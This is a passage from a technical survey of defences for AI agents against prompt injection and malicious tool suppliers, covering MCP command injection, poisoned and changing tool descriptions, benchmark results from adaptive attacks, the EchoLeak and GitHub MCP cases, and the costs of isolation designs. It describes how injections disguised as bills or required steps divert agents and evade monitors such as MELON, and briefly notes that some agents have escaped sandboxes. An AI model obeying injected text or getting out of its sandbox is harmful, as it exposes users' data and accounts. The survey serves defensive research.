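Installing a local MCP server means running a program. A configuration entry gives a command and its arguments, and the client's development kit runs the command and exchanges messages with the new process through standard input and output (stdio). In April 2026, the security company OX Security published research on products that let outsiders influence this command, for example through a settings page. The kit ran whatever command it received. If the command did not start an MCP server, the kit returned an error only after running it.

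OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* lists ten vulnerable products and reports that the company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms. It estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, but that number is hard to assess because the danger arises only where outside text can reach the command.

OX Security considers this a design flaw in the official kits, which Anthropic created. It proposed that developers let users choose only from a predefined list of permitted commands, or that the kit require an explicit setting before it runs arbitrary commands. A change in the kits would protect every product built on them. The researchers argue that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security specialists, cannot each be expected to find the problem.

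Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that developers were responsible for checking the input. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, it said this was not a valid vulnerability because changing the configuration file "requires explicit user permission". According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, LangChain, FastMCP and Cursor, whose products also start local servers, gave similar answers. Google called the behaviour a known issue and planned no near-term fix.

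Asking for the user's permission did not prevent every attack. Windsurf, a coding editor, let its agent write to its own adapter configuration. Hidden instructions in a web page led the agent to add a new local server, and the command that starts the server ran without another click from the user. In LangFlow, a tool for building agents, an attacker did not need to log in. An agent should therefore have no write access to its own adapter configuration. If the assistant in the running example had such access, a stranger could use an email to add a seventh tool and choose the command that starts it.

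The safe list that OX Security recommends must specify the whole command, including its arguments. Flowise, another agent builder, already allowed only certain programs, but the researchers got around this by using an option in one of them that runs other commands.

Anthropic left the kits' behaviour unchanged but revised its security policy to recommend caution with MCP adapters, especially those that use stdio. OX Security marked three of the ten products on its list as patched: LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT. Anthropic is no longer solely responsible for the protocol, which it donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. MCP's security documentation now lists attacks between a client and its local server as intended behaviour, not vulnerabilities, on the grounds that both programs may run with the same privileges.

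### What pinning, signing and review can stop

Developers can pin an adapter, or fix the exact version that the application uses. They can detect changes to a file by comparing its hash, a short value computed from its contents, with one recorded earlier. If the application instead fetches the newest release each time it starts, an attacker who has taken over the supplier's account can send it malicious code.

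Checking a hash of the code would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the adapter changed its description on the second start without changing its files. The client would also have had to hash the description it approved and compare that hash with the hash of each description it later received. When a server runs on the supplier's own machines, the client never sees the code, so it can hash only the description.

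| Defence | Instructions hidden from the start | Change after approval | Hostile code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the adapter's files | Does not detect them | Blocks altered files but not a description that the same files change | Blocks only code added later |
| Hash of the description | Does not detect them | Blocks a new description but not new behaviour behind the old one | No protection |
| Signed releases | Block text from impostors | Block updates from impostors | Block code from impostors |
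| Reviewed registry | Depends on the reviewer | Helps only if someone reviews updates | Depends on the reviewer |
| Renewed consent | Depends on what the user reads at installation | Reveals a new description | No protection |
| Descriptions kept from the planner | Cannot steer the planner | New text cannot steer the planner | No protection |

Pinning an adapter's version also preserves that version's flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) describes a WhatsApp adapter that, before version 0.2.1, accepted requests without a login, so other callers could use it to send messages and steal files. A developer who had pinned an earlier version would have remained vulnerable until someone changed the pin.

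A signature shows that the holder of a particular key published a release. It protects against someone who copies a well-known adapter's name, but not against a supplier who turns hostile. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are still working on identity, and the protocol's Security Interest Group has the task of setting requirements for proving that a server is what it claims to be.

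Registries could examine adapters before users install them, but OX Security placed a test adapter in nine of the eleven registries it tried. The company still advises users to install only from verified sources such as the official GitHub MCP Registry.

Asking users to approve a tool again after it changed would have made the change in the WhatsApp attack visible. ETDI, a 2025 proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, combines this repeat approval with signing. The client stores the version and hash of each approved tool definition and asks for approval again when either changes. Users still have to notice what is wrong with the new text, and if a supplier updates often, they will get used to approving changes without reading them.

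Another defence is to keep suppliers' tool descriptions away from the planner, which does not rely on anyone noticing an attack. ACE does this by planning before it looks at the installed apps. In a simpler design, the assistant's developer writes a description for each approved tool and discards the supplier's version. MCP allows this. According to the documentation for agent-browser, a tool agents use to operate a browser, MCP does not require an application to put suppliers' descriptions in the model's main instructions. However, the developer has to rewrite a description whenever the tool changes, and users can no longer add arbitrary adapters themselves. Hostile text can still arrive in a tool's results.

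### When a tool changes while a call is waiting

Even when the supplier is honest, a tool may change while a call waits for the user's approval, because the operator updates the server or returns to an earlier release. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. If a call to create a repository omits the privacy setting, version 1.4.0 makes the repository private and version 1.3.0 makes it public. A model that has read the 1.4.0 description can correctly omit the setting to create a private repository. If the operator returns to 1.3.0 before the call runs, the repository will be public, even though the call still matches what the user approved.

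The researchers reproduced the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. They changed a test tool's default recipient while 12 calls were waiting for permission, and all 12 went to the new recipient. Comparing tool descriptions would not catch every case. For example, two releases of a Git adapter had the same relevant description, but only the older one let a certain argument create a file.

Their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties a call to the implementation behind the description that the model read. When the model proposes the call, the trusted host records that implementation and may also record one approved successor. Let A(t) be the set of implementations that may still run the call at time t, with the call proposed at time 0. The rule is

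A(t₂) ⊆ A(t₁) ⊆ A(0) whenever t₂ ≥ t₁ ≥ 0.

Later events can remove an implementation from the set but never add one. A gateway in front of the tools runs the original while it is available. The gateway may use the successor only once the operator has fully retired the original and the outcome of every earlier call to the original is known. If neither can run, the call fails. The model must then propose it again under the new description, and any approval the application requires must be given again.

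The successor must also be safe for this particular call. A reviewer writes a profile of how the tool's source code turns arguments into effects, such as creating a public repository. Software uses the profile to predict the successor's effects, and the host accepts the successor only if

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects.

The software checks the second part. The first part is an assumption that rests on the reviewer's profile.

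Kim and Kang tested formation-consistent dispatch on six calls that the model had formed under GitHub's version 1.4.0 before 1.3.0 replaced it. Three calls explicitly specified a private repository and three omitted the setting. The rule completed the first three and stopped the others. Strict pinning stopped all six, while a rule that accepted the older release for every call completed all six and made three repositories public. Six calls is a small sample, but these outcomes follow directly from the rules. It is less certain how well profiles will cover real software. Four profiles handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes, and the other three releases needed human intervention because their code had a new structure.

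The method guarantees only which implementation runs, so if the weather adapter was already malicious when the model read its description, the gateway would still run the malicious version. The method also relies on trusted people to register releases and on a gateway that every call passes through. An assistant's developer cannot impose the method alone on a server that a supplier runs.

### Tools that web pages supply

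WebMCP lets a website offer its own tools to an agent in the user's browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that such an agent may work inside the user's logged-in accounts, and distinguishes two dangers. A malicious manifest hides instructions in the names, parameters or descriptions of a site's tools. Contaminated output occurs when an honest site's tool returns someone else's text, such as a user comment. Google began a public trial of WebMCP with Chrome 149, according to Chrome for Developers.

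Pinning works poorly here because the site registers its tools through code on the page and can supply different ones on the next visit. There is also no installation step at which the user could review them.

The guidance for agent developers therefore relies on limits that apply when a tool is used. The agent should contact only sites relevant to the task, reject tool results above a fixed length, and ask the user to confirm actions. It should assume that a tool changes something unless the tool's description or "read-only" mark clearly indicates otherwise. The guidance also recommends spotlighting, classifiers that look for injected instructions, and a critic, though these protections are less predictable. The critic is a second model that compares each proposed call with the user's request. Google uses one in Chrome's own agent and keeps it isolated from untrusted content.

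Chrome for Developers also advises websites to mark their tools' results as untrusted when they contain outside text, mark actions such as payments as consequential, and keep each tool description within 500 characters. If an honest shop follows this advice, the agent can treat customer reviews, which may be contaminated, with more suspicion than prices.

The same marks offer no protection against a malicious manifest, because the attacker writes them. A hostile shop could describe a tool as a stock check, mark it read-only and have it place an order. Limiting the agent to relevant sites would not help if the user had asked about that shop, and the critic would receive only a harmless name and plausible arguments. If the agent skips confirmation for tools marked read-only, the shop controls whether the user is asked. Honouring that mark only for sites that the user or the agent's developer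 has chosen to trust would be safer.

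## How well the boundaries hold in attacks and in real products

Most of the attack success rates reported so far come from attacks written before the defence existed or for a different system. A real attacker can study a product, learn what it blocks and write new attacks.

### Why a good score on fixed attacks proves little

A benchmark with a fixed list of injections measures how a defence handles that list, and developers can end up fitting the defence to it, for instance by training a model on similar examples. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that defences with almost perfect scores on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust; at best, it can show that people tried hard to break the defence and failed.

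Most benchmarks also count single attempts, while a stranger can send the assistant a new email every day. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. For its Claude Opus 4.5 model in coding tasks, Anthropic measured 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, as quoted in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). The measured rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

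### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or revised to defeat a particular defence. In their automated attacks, a program writes a batch of texts, scores each one by how the defended system responds, and uses the most promising to write the next batch. In one version, the attacking model also learns from these scores through reinforcement learning. The researchers separately ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 people tried to mislead defended agents in AgentDojo.

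| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Result of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success against each |
| Training the model to resist | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% success |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% success against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
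| A check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% success against MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. The other ten defences deal with prompt injection. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. StruQ let through 7% of attacks when ACE's developers used it for comparison, but it failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried.

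The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results, and raises an alarm if the second run makes any of the same tool calls as the first. An attacker who did not know this succeeded 76% of the time, while one who did succeeded 95% of the time by writing text that told the model to behave well whenever it was summarising.

Human contestants did better than the automated search. They beat all 40 challenges. On a set of scenarios the researchers used to compare the two, the contestants as a group succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

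These attackers received more feedback than most real ones would. The automated search had access to the filters' confidence scores, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. But an attacker who buys the same product can practise on a private copy, so a designer cannot count on keeping this feedback secret.

All twelve defences tried to make a model resist hostile text or to detect that text. None used architectural measures such as fixing the plan in advance, isolating a tool or tracking data. The study is strong evidence against using a model or a filter as the only boundary, but it doesn't show how well the designs in the earlier sections would hold up against the same attackers.

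### Attacks on newer models

Researchers later examined whether better models have made such boundaries unnecessary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

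In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues examined what successful injections look like. Text that claimed authority, such as a fake system alert, often worked on the small model Qwen3-4B at the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such text or asked the user for more details. The injections that succeeded against GPT-5 looked like content the task required. One was written as payment details on a bill, and another presented the attacker's action as a step required before the user's request could proceed.

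This shift affects which boundary to choose. A filter can check for text that tries to override the user, but a plausible bill contains little such text. A fixed plan doesn't help either if it takes the account number from the bill, so such a payment needs the stricter FIDES rule that requires a trusted recipient.

The attacks did not transfer easily between models. Injections built from token strings optimised for Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an attacker usually needs access to the target model. The quality of the attacking model also made a large difference. When the researchers searched for one text that worked across many tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.4% of attacks, while GPT-5 succeeded against itself in 4.7%.

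Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) took this further with current models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for one purpose while a tool result contains text from an attacker, who wants the agent to make a harmless call to an unrelated tool. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a blood pressure reading. They chose harmless goals so that a model could not pass just by recognising a dangerous action.

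Sixteen attacking agents work on each scenario in pairs. They can test up to 320 texts in total, see which have come closest and leave notes for one another. An attack counts as successful only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments. The table shows the results with Google's strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as the attacker.

| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts |
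|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted far better than the others, but its score depends on which model attacks it. It resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, but failed in 13 when the attacker was a copy of Argon. A model that passes every test today may therefore fail against a stronger attacker released a few months later. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was better than weaker attackers at making the planted call look like a step the user's task depended on, much like the injections that had worked on GPT-5.

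The rates are probably higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve against a product, because the researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models and gave the attackers partial credit for near misses. In a smaller test with those protections on, the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The study did not test any architectural defence. In its scenarios, the planted call is unrelated to the user's task, so a planner that fixed its calls before reading any tool result could not have made that call.

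### Adaptive attacks on architectural defences

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools, argue that architectural defences have not yet faced an independent test as demanding as the one Nasr and colleagues ran. Developers have reported near-zero attack success for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent mainly on fixed benchmarks. The twelve broken defences had also earned their reputation on fixed benchmarks.

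The comparison has limits, because when ordinary code decides what runs, an attacker must both fool the model and do harm through calls that the code allows. A proof such as the fence theorem already assumes that the model obeys hostile text, so cleverer wording alone cannot defeat it. An attacker would instead look for parts of the system that the proof takes for granted. Narisetty and colleagues say a proper test should target labels that outsiders can influence, users who approve requests, and leaks through the agent's choices. Any model that helps write the policy is another target.

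They tried that last route against Progent, which lets a language model update the list of permitted calls as the agent works. In their injection, they described the malicious action as a routine step someone had already authorised, hoping the updating model would permit it. The agent and the updating model were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and each result is the average of three runs on AgentDojo.

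| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the milder wording aimed at the updating model made the agent less likely to obey. In the banking tasks, however, the adaptive attack succeeded roughly twice as often as the standard one. This increase of 1.8 percentage points is larger than either standard deviation they report (0.7 and 1.3), although they dismiss it as within one standard deviation. The workspace tasks don't test Progent because the undefended agent ignored every injection there.

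Narisetty and colleagues stress that their study is small and used a single handwritten attack template. Progent's developers had tested their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o and reported similar success rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%. The results suggest that a check on tool calls is harder to bypass than a filter, but neither study used an attacker as strong as the swarm that broke a third of the scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon.

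In the earlier sections, the clearest successful attack on an architectural defence was against IsolateGPT, whose attackers studied the design and sent text to a model in the hub. CaMeL's known gaps lie in its assumptions. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, it relies on a trusted request and correct policies, and an attacker may still leak data through side channels or by combining flows that are each permitted. For instance, a policy might let the assistant copy project notes into a shared calendar and also send that calendar to guests, which together would send the notes outside. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels, one of which leaks information through an error that the attacker triggers.

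A larger test supports the case for putting checks in ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups by an agent that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The defences had to protect particular secrets planted in the system. An email assistant has a harder job, because almost any message in the inbox could be private, so a filter can't be given a short list of what to look for.

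### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Real products provide a different kind of evidence because their designers had to make them useful as well as safe. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a company's mail and documents and placing the relevant text in the model's context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports that his team at Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Copilot by sending an email, without the victim having to click on anything.

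Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for catching injections and got around a measure that removes links from Copilot's answers. Copilot had no boundary between the stranger's email and the company's private text, because one model read both. Aim Labs calls this a "scope violation". The attacker could reach anything in Copilot's context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

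*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the way data leaves in EchoLeak as an extended version of a familiar attack, in which the model writes private data into the web address of a link in its answer. In the familiar version, the data leaves when the user clicks the link. A policy engine that checks only tool calls would miss this kind of attack, because the model only writes text, and the application that displays the text creates the connection. The engine therefore also has to check links and images in answers, and treat each outside address as a recipient.

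Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that customers had nothing to install and that there was no evidence of malicious use. It quotes Microsoft's advisory as saying the flaw let an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network". That wording does not show whether Microsoft separated outside mail from company files or only blocked this particular route for getting data out, in which case an attacker would only need to find another route.

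### The GitHub MCP server

The attack on GitHub's MCP server worked similarly but had no comparable fix. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports that the company's automated scanner for risky tool combinations helped find the vulnerability. In the demonstration, a user with one public and one private repository asked an agent in Claude Desktop to work on GitHub. A hostile issue in the public repository led the agent to disclose data from the private one.

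Two boundaries were missing. The server acted with the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so it could access the private repository. Nothing then prevented the agent from copying private text to a public place. The server's code worked as its developers intended, so correcting the code would not have removed the problem. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* calls it a flaw with "no obvious fix".

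Invariant's researchers told DevClass that developers could avoid the attack by checking each action before approving it, but they suspected that many had chosen "always allow". BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs.

Restricting access would have prevented the leak, since an agent with a token for only the public repository can't read the private code. That doesn't help a developer whose task involves both repositories, so a flow rule would fit better there. If the private code carries a label listing its permitted readers, the policy engine can let the agent read both repositories but block it from putting the private code in a public pull request.

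Microsoft could change Copilot for every customer at once, but GitHub supplies only the server, and someone else makes the application that puts public and private text in one context.

In April 2026, OX Security published a flaw in Windsurf that let a web page run commands on the user's machine. The missing boundary was between the agent and its own settings, so separating mail from files would not have prevented the attack.

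All three cases are demonstrations by researchers, so they show what attackers could have done but not how often they do it. There are signs that real attackers are interested. Google's April 2026 study of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, found planted instructions ranging from pranks to attempted data theft, and a 32% increase in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, cites these figures and notes that no widely known disaster at a large company had yet occurred.

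### What products had adopted by 2026

McKerchar also reports that no version of CaMeL was ready for production use, and that no mainstream agent program had adopted either CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. He names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Yet the companies behind two of these products had published such designs. Google DeepMind, part of the company that makes Gemini CLI, developed CaMeL, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, developed FIDES.

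He wrote this after April 2026, but these products change quickly, so the claim may be out of date for some of them. Product makers mostly document other kinds of separation, which limit what the agent's process can access or add a second check on its calls. These still leave the main model reading hostile text while it chooses what to do.

| Product or standard | Documented separation | What a misled model can still do |
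|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Limits on files and network access, enforced by the operating system if the user turns them on | Use any tool or credential available inside those limits |
| OpenClaw | A container for each session's tool calls, if the user turns it on | Use any tool or credential available inside the container |
| OpenAI's Codex | A separate cloud sandbox for each task | Use any tool available for that task |
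| Chrome's own agent | A second model, kept away from untrusted content, that compares each call with the user's request | Make a harmful call that the second model wrongly accepts |
| Model Context Protocol | Servers that cannot read one another's data | Call tools on every connected server, unless the host refuses |

Chrome's agent comes closest to the designs in the earlier sections because Google isolates one model from hostile pages. However, that model only checks calls that the main model proposes, whereas in the dual-model pattern the protected model does the planning.

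Sandboxes are the most common boundary in these products, but McKerchar says most agent programs leave them off by default, so many users may not have one. OpenClaw's documentation describes its containers as "not a perfect security boundary". Some agents have also escaped from sandboxes because someone told them to or because they could not finish a task inside. Isolation also depends on correct configuration. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let its models reach real organisations.

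Separation of credentials is at a similar stage. Several tools already act as credential brokers, but if the agent writes the whole request, a misled model can address it to an attacker's server, and a broker that doesn't check the destination will attach the key and send it there. McKerchar proposes a "sealed" tool, in which the broker also builds the request from a fixed schema and contacts only addresses on that tool's list. The agent chooses the tool and its arguments but cannot change the destination. McKerchar found no single project that supplied all of this, so a company has to assemble it.

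For now, McKerchar advises companies to assume that attackers will mislead the model and to start with the three to five most sensitive connections, such as payments and identity management. A company can wrap each connection as a sealed tool in its own container. For the policy engine, he suggests Cedar, a language for writing access rules, in a mode that only records what it would have refused. This shows the company which legitimate calls its rules would block before it enforces them. Sophos sells network and computer monitoring, and two of McKerchar's seven recommendations rely on such products, though the sealed tools and access rules don't require them.

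## What the separation costs to build and run

Cost is one plausible reason few products have adopted a protected planner. The process boundaries themselves add little expense, but each compartment that contains a model adds model calls, which take time and money, and someone has to write and maintain the rules at every boundary.

### Where IsolateGPT's extra time goes

Wu and colleagues timed IsolateGPT against VanillaGPT, the same assistant without isolation, on 103 requests from LangChain's benchmarks. They report an overhead of under 30% for 75.73% of the requests, rising to 1.24× at the 90th percentile and 1.80× at the 95th. The last two figures must refer to added time, because a total of 1.24 times the original would be only a 24% increase, and about a quarter of the requests had overheads of 30% or more. The slowest tenth of requests therefore took more than twice as long with isolation.

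The slow requests were mainly those that needed several apps, as the average times show.

| Kind of request | Requests | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

The 30% figure depends on this mix of requests, because 62 of the 103 used one app or none. Response time will probably double for an assistant that mostly combines mail, files and a calendar.

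Almost all the extra time was spent running models. For requests with several apps, planning and memory lookups in the spokes caused 80% of the increase, and the same work in the hub caused 17%. Everything else, including starting processes and passing messages, caused less than 3%. Planning is slow partly because every spoke's model receives a list of all the functions IsolateGPT supports. Wu and colleagues suggest giving each spoke only the functions it is likely to need, and having the hub search frequently used apps first.

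The measured times include starting every spoke from scratch, which a working system could avoid by keeping spokes running between requests. But they leave out the time a user would spend reading the permission dialogs, because the researchers granted all permissions automatically.

On a sample of a tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much as the unprotected VanillaGPT. Wu and colleagues note that an August 2024 version of GPT-4o cost about a twelfth as much as the GPT-4 version they tested. If IsolateGPT used the same number of tokens on both models, running it on the newer one would cost less than a sixth of what VanillaGPT cost on the older one.

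Isolation did not reduce the number of tasks completed. Both systems gave the correct final result for every request that used one app or several independent apps, and for 95% of the requests in which apps exchanged data.

### ACE's price, phase by phase

ACE's running time is split differently because it runs the plan without a model. Li and colleagues measured each phase on the LangChain tasks. The table shows their results with GPT-4o in both planners, and with o3-mini, a reasoning model, replacing GPT-4o for matching abstract apps to installed ones.

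| Matching model | Task | Price per request | Abstract planning | Matching | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One typing tool | $0.01 | 3.0 s | 2.2 s | 5.7 s | 10.8 s |
| GPT-4o | 26 typing tools | $0.55 | 6.4 s | 8.9 s | 5.4 s | 20.0 s |
| GPT-4o | 17 database tools | $0.19 | 8.2 s | 4.3 s | 3.2 s | 15.7 s |
| o3-mini | One typing tool | $0.01 | 3.5 s | 11.1 s | 5.6 s | 20.1 s |
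| o3-mini | 26 typing tools | $0.49 | 5.1 s | 38.8 s | 5.0 s | 48.0 s |
| o3-mini | 17 database tools | $0.11 | 6.3 s | 19.3 s | 2.8 s | 28.2 s |

(For the 26-tool task, the published totals are slightly lower than the sum of the phases.)

A designer can choose a different model for each part of the system. Using o3-mini for matching made that step four to five times slower and did not improve utility on these tasks.

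Execution takes three to six seconds, mainly to create the containers and pass messages between them. Keeping containers ready would save some of this time. But a hostile app could leave files or altered settings in a reused container, so the orchestrator would have to reset it between requests.

Li and colleagues compare ACE's 11.7 seconds on the single-tool task, using GPT-4.1, with IsolateGPT's 39.2 seconds, using the older GPT-4. Even VanillaGPT needed 32 seconds on GPT-4, so most of the difference probably comes from the models, and the comparison is weak evidence about the two architectures. It also lacks an unprotected agent on GPT-4.1, which would show how much time ACE adds.

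### Why matching becomes expensive

ACE's concrete planner judges one abstract app against one installed app at a time. If a plan contains A abstract operations and the user has installed C tools, it needs up to

A × C

judgements. With 5 operations and 26 tools, that is 5 × 26 = 130. An undivided agent reads all 26 descriptions in a single prompt, which is far cheaper but allows QuickRide's description to turn the model against MetroHail.

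Batching, which means sending many judgements to the model provider at once, shortens the wait, but the provider still charges for each judgement. ACE's results fit this pattern. The price with GPT-4o was 55 times as high for the task with 26 tools as for the task with one, while matching took about four times as long. Putting several comparisons into one prompt would also reduce the price, but it would put the suppliers' descriptions back in a shared context.

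**Filtering** removes unlikely pairs before a model evaluates them. ACE does this by comparing embeddings. If three tools remain for each of the five operations, the 130 judgements fall to 15. If the filter is too strict, it discards the right tool and the task fails. Any filter is also less useful when the tools are similar. The 26 typing tools differ only in the letter they type, so the filter presumably removed few of them.

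**Caching** stores a judgement for later use. The cache has to record the exact text of both descriptions, so that the old approval no longer applies if a supplier changes a tool's description. The benefit to ACE would be limited because its model invents new abstract apps for each request, and a small change in wording would cause a cache miss.

ToolFence avoids the wording problem by caching the form of a permission instead of its text. Li, Cao and Xiao found that the full system took 1.8 times as long as an unprotected agent on Agent Security Bench, compared with 2.4 times without the cache and 2.2 times without automatic approval of harmless reads. Removing either feature did not affect the attack success rate. Asking a model about every call took 3.6 times as long.

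### Measurements from 2026

The figures for ACE and IsolateGPT come from models dating from 2023 to 2025, and prices and speeds have changed since. The ratio of a protected agent's running time to an unprotected agent's on the same model is more useful than the number of seconds, and several papers from 2026 report it.

*AttriGuard* (2026) presents a check that repeats each step with the instructions in tool results weakened, and blocks any original call that the model does not make again. The paper also times CaMeL and IPIGuard. IPIGuard fixes a graph of tool calls in advance but lets the agent make any further read-only calls. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) compares Tool-Guard, which uses isolated planning to defend against poisoned tool descriptions, with Progent and DRIFT. DRIFT combines changing rules with isolation of injected text. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays parts of a task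 to check whether untrusted content caused a proposed action. *AgentBouncer* (2026) protects coding agents by having a model review critical requests to the operating system.

| System | Time compared with an unprotected agent | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 1.2 times | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
| ToolFence | 1.6 times | Li, Cao and Xiao |
| AgentBouncer | 1.8 times | *AgentBouncer* |
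| AgentSentry | 2.2 times | *AgentSentry* |
| AttriGuard | 2.8 to 2.9 times | *AttriGuard* |
| Tool-Guard | 3.7 times | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
| IPIGuard | 3.6 to 9.0 times | *AttriGuard* |
| DRIFT | 7.3 times | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
| CaMeL | 7.4 to 14.4 times | *AttriGuard* and Li, Cao and Xiao |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The figures for the slowest systems also come from competitors. Still, two teams timed CaMeL independently and got similar results, and the times that GAAP's own developers reported amount to a 6.7-fold increase. Systems that write and run a whole program under data tracking are clearly much slower than those that check calls as they arrive. *AttriGuard* puts the increase for CaMeL and IPIGuard at "one to two orders of magnitude", which is more than its own figures show.

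Much of the difference in overhead comes from how many judgements each system has a model make. AgentBouncer's model made 7.8 decisions per software-repair task, which raised the time from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%, or about a third of a cent. AgentSentinel, a similar system, made 63.7 model calls per task and raised the cost by 364%. AgentSpec, which uses written rules and no model, added almost no overhead. AgentBouncer would be cheaper with a longer list of resources that its code can allow or block without calling the model, but *AgentBouncer* warns that such a list could overfit to the attacks in the test set.

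A slower system does not always use more tokens. Tool-Guard took about three times as long as Progent but used less than half as many tokens. A designer might therefore choose Progent if users need quick responses, or Tool-Guard if the budget is tight.

A defense's measured overhead also depends on whether the agent was under attack. An unprotected agent wastes steps on the attacker's task, which makes the protected agent look faster by comparison. AgentSentry took 2.2 times as long as an unprotected agent on tasks without an attack and 1.9 times as long under attack. The higher figure is the better guide because most of an assistant's work involves no attack.

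*AttriGuard*'s figures for the other systems come from runs under attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL used 126,572 input tokens per task, 10.6 times the unprotected agent's 11,924. It also completed more tasks, 42% against 33%, because the unprotected agent was so often diverted from its task, so the ratio per completed task is lower, at 8.4. With Llama 3.3 70B, the ratio rises from 3.9 per task to 4.7 per completed task, because CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

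A fixed structure can occasionally help with ordinary tasks too. When there was no attack, Gemini completed 74% of the tasks with IPIGuard and 58% without it. According to *AttriGuard*, Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time, and the graph of planned calls made it continue. Llama showed no such gain.

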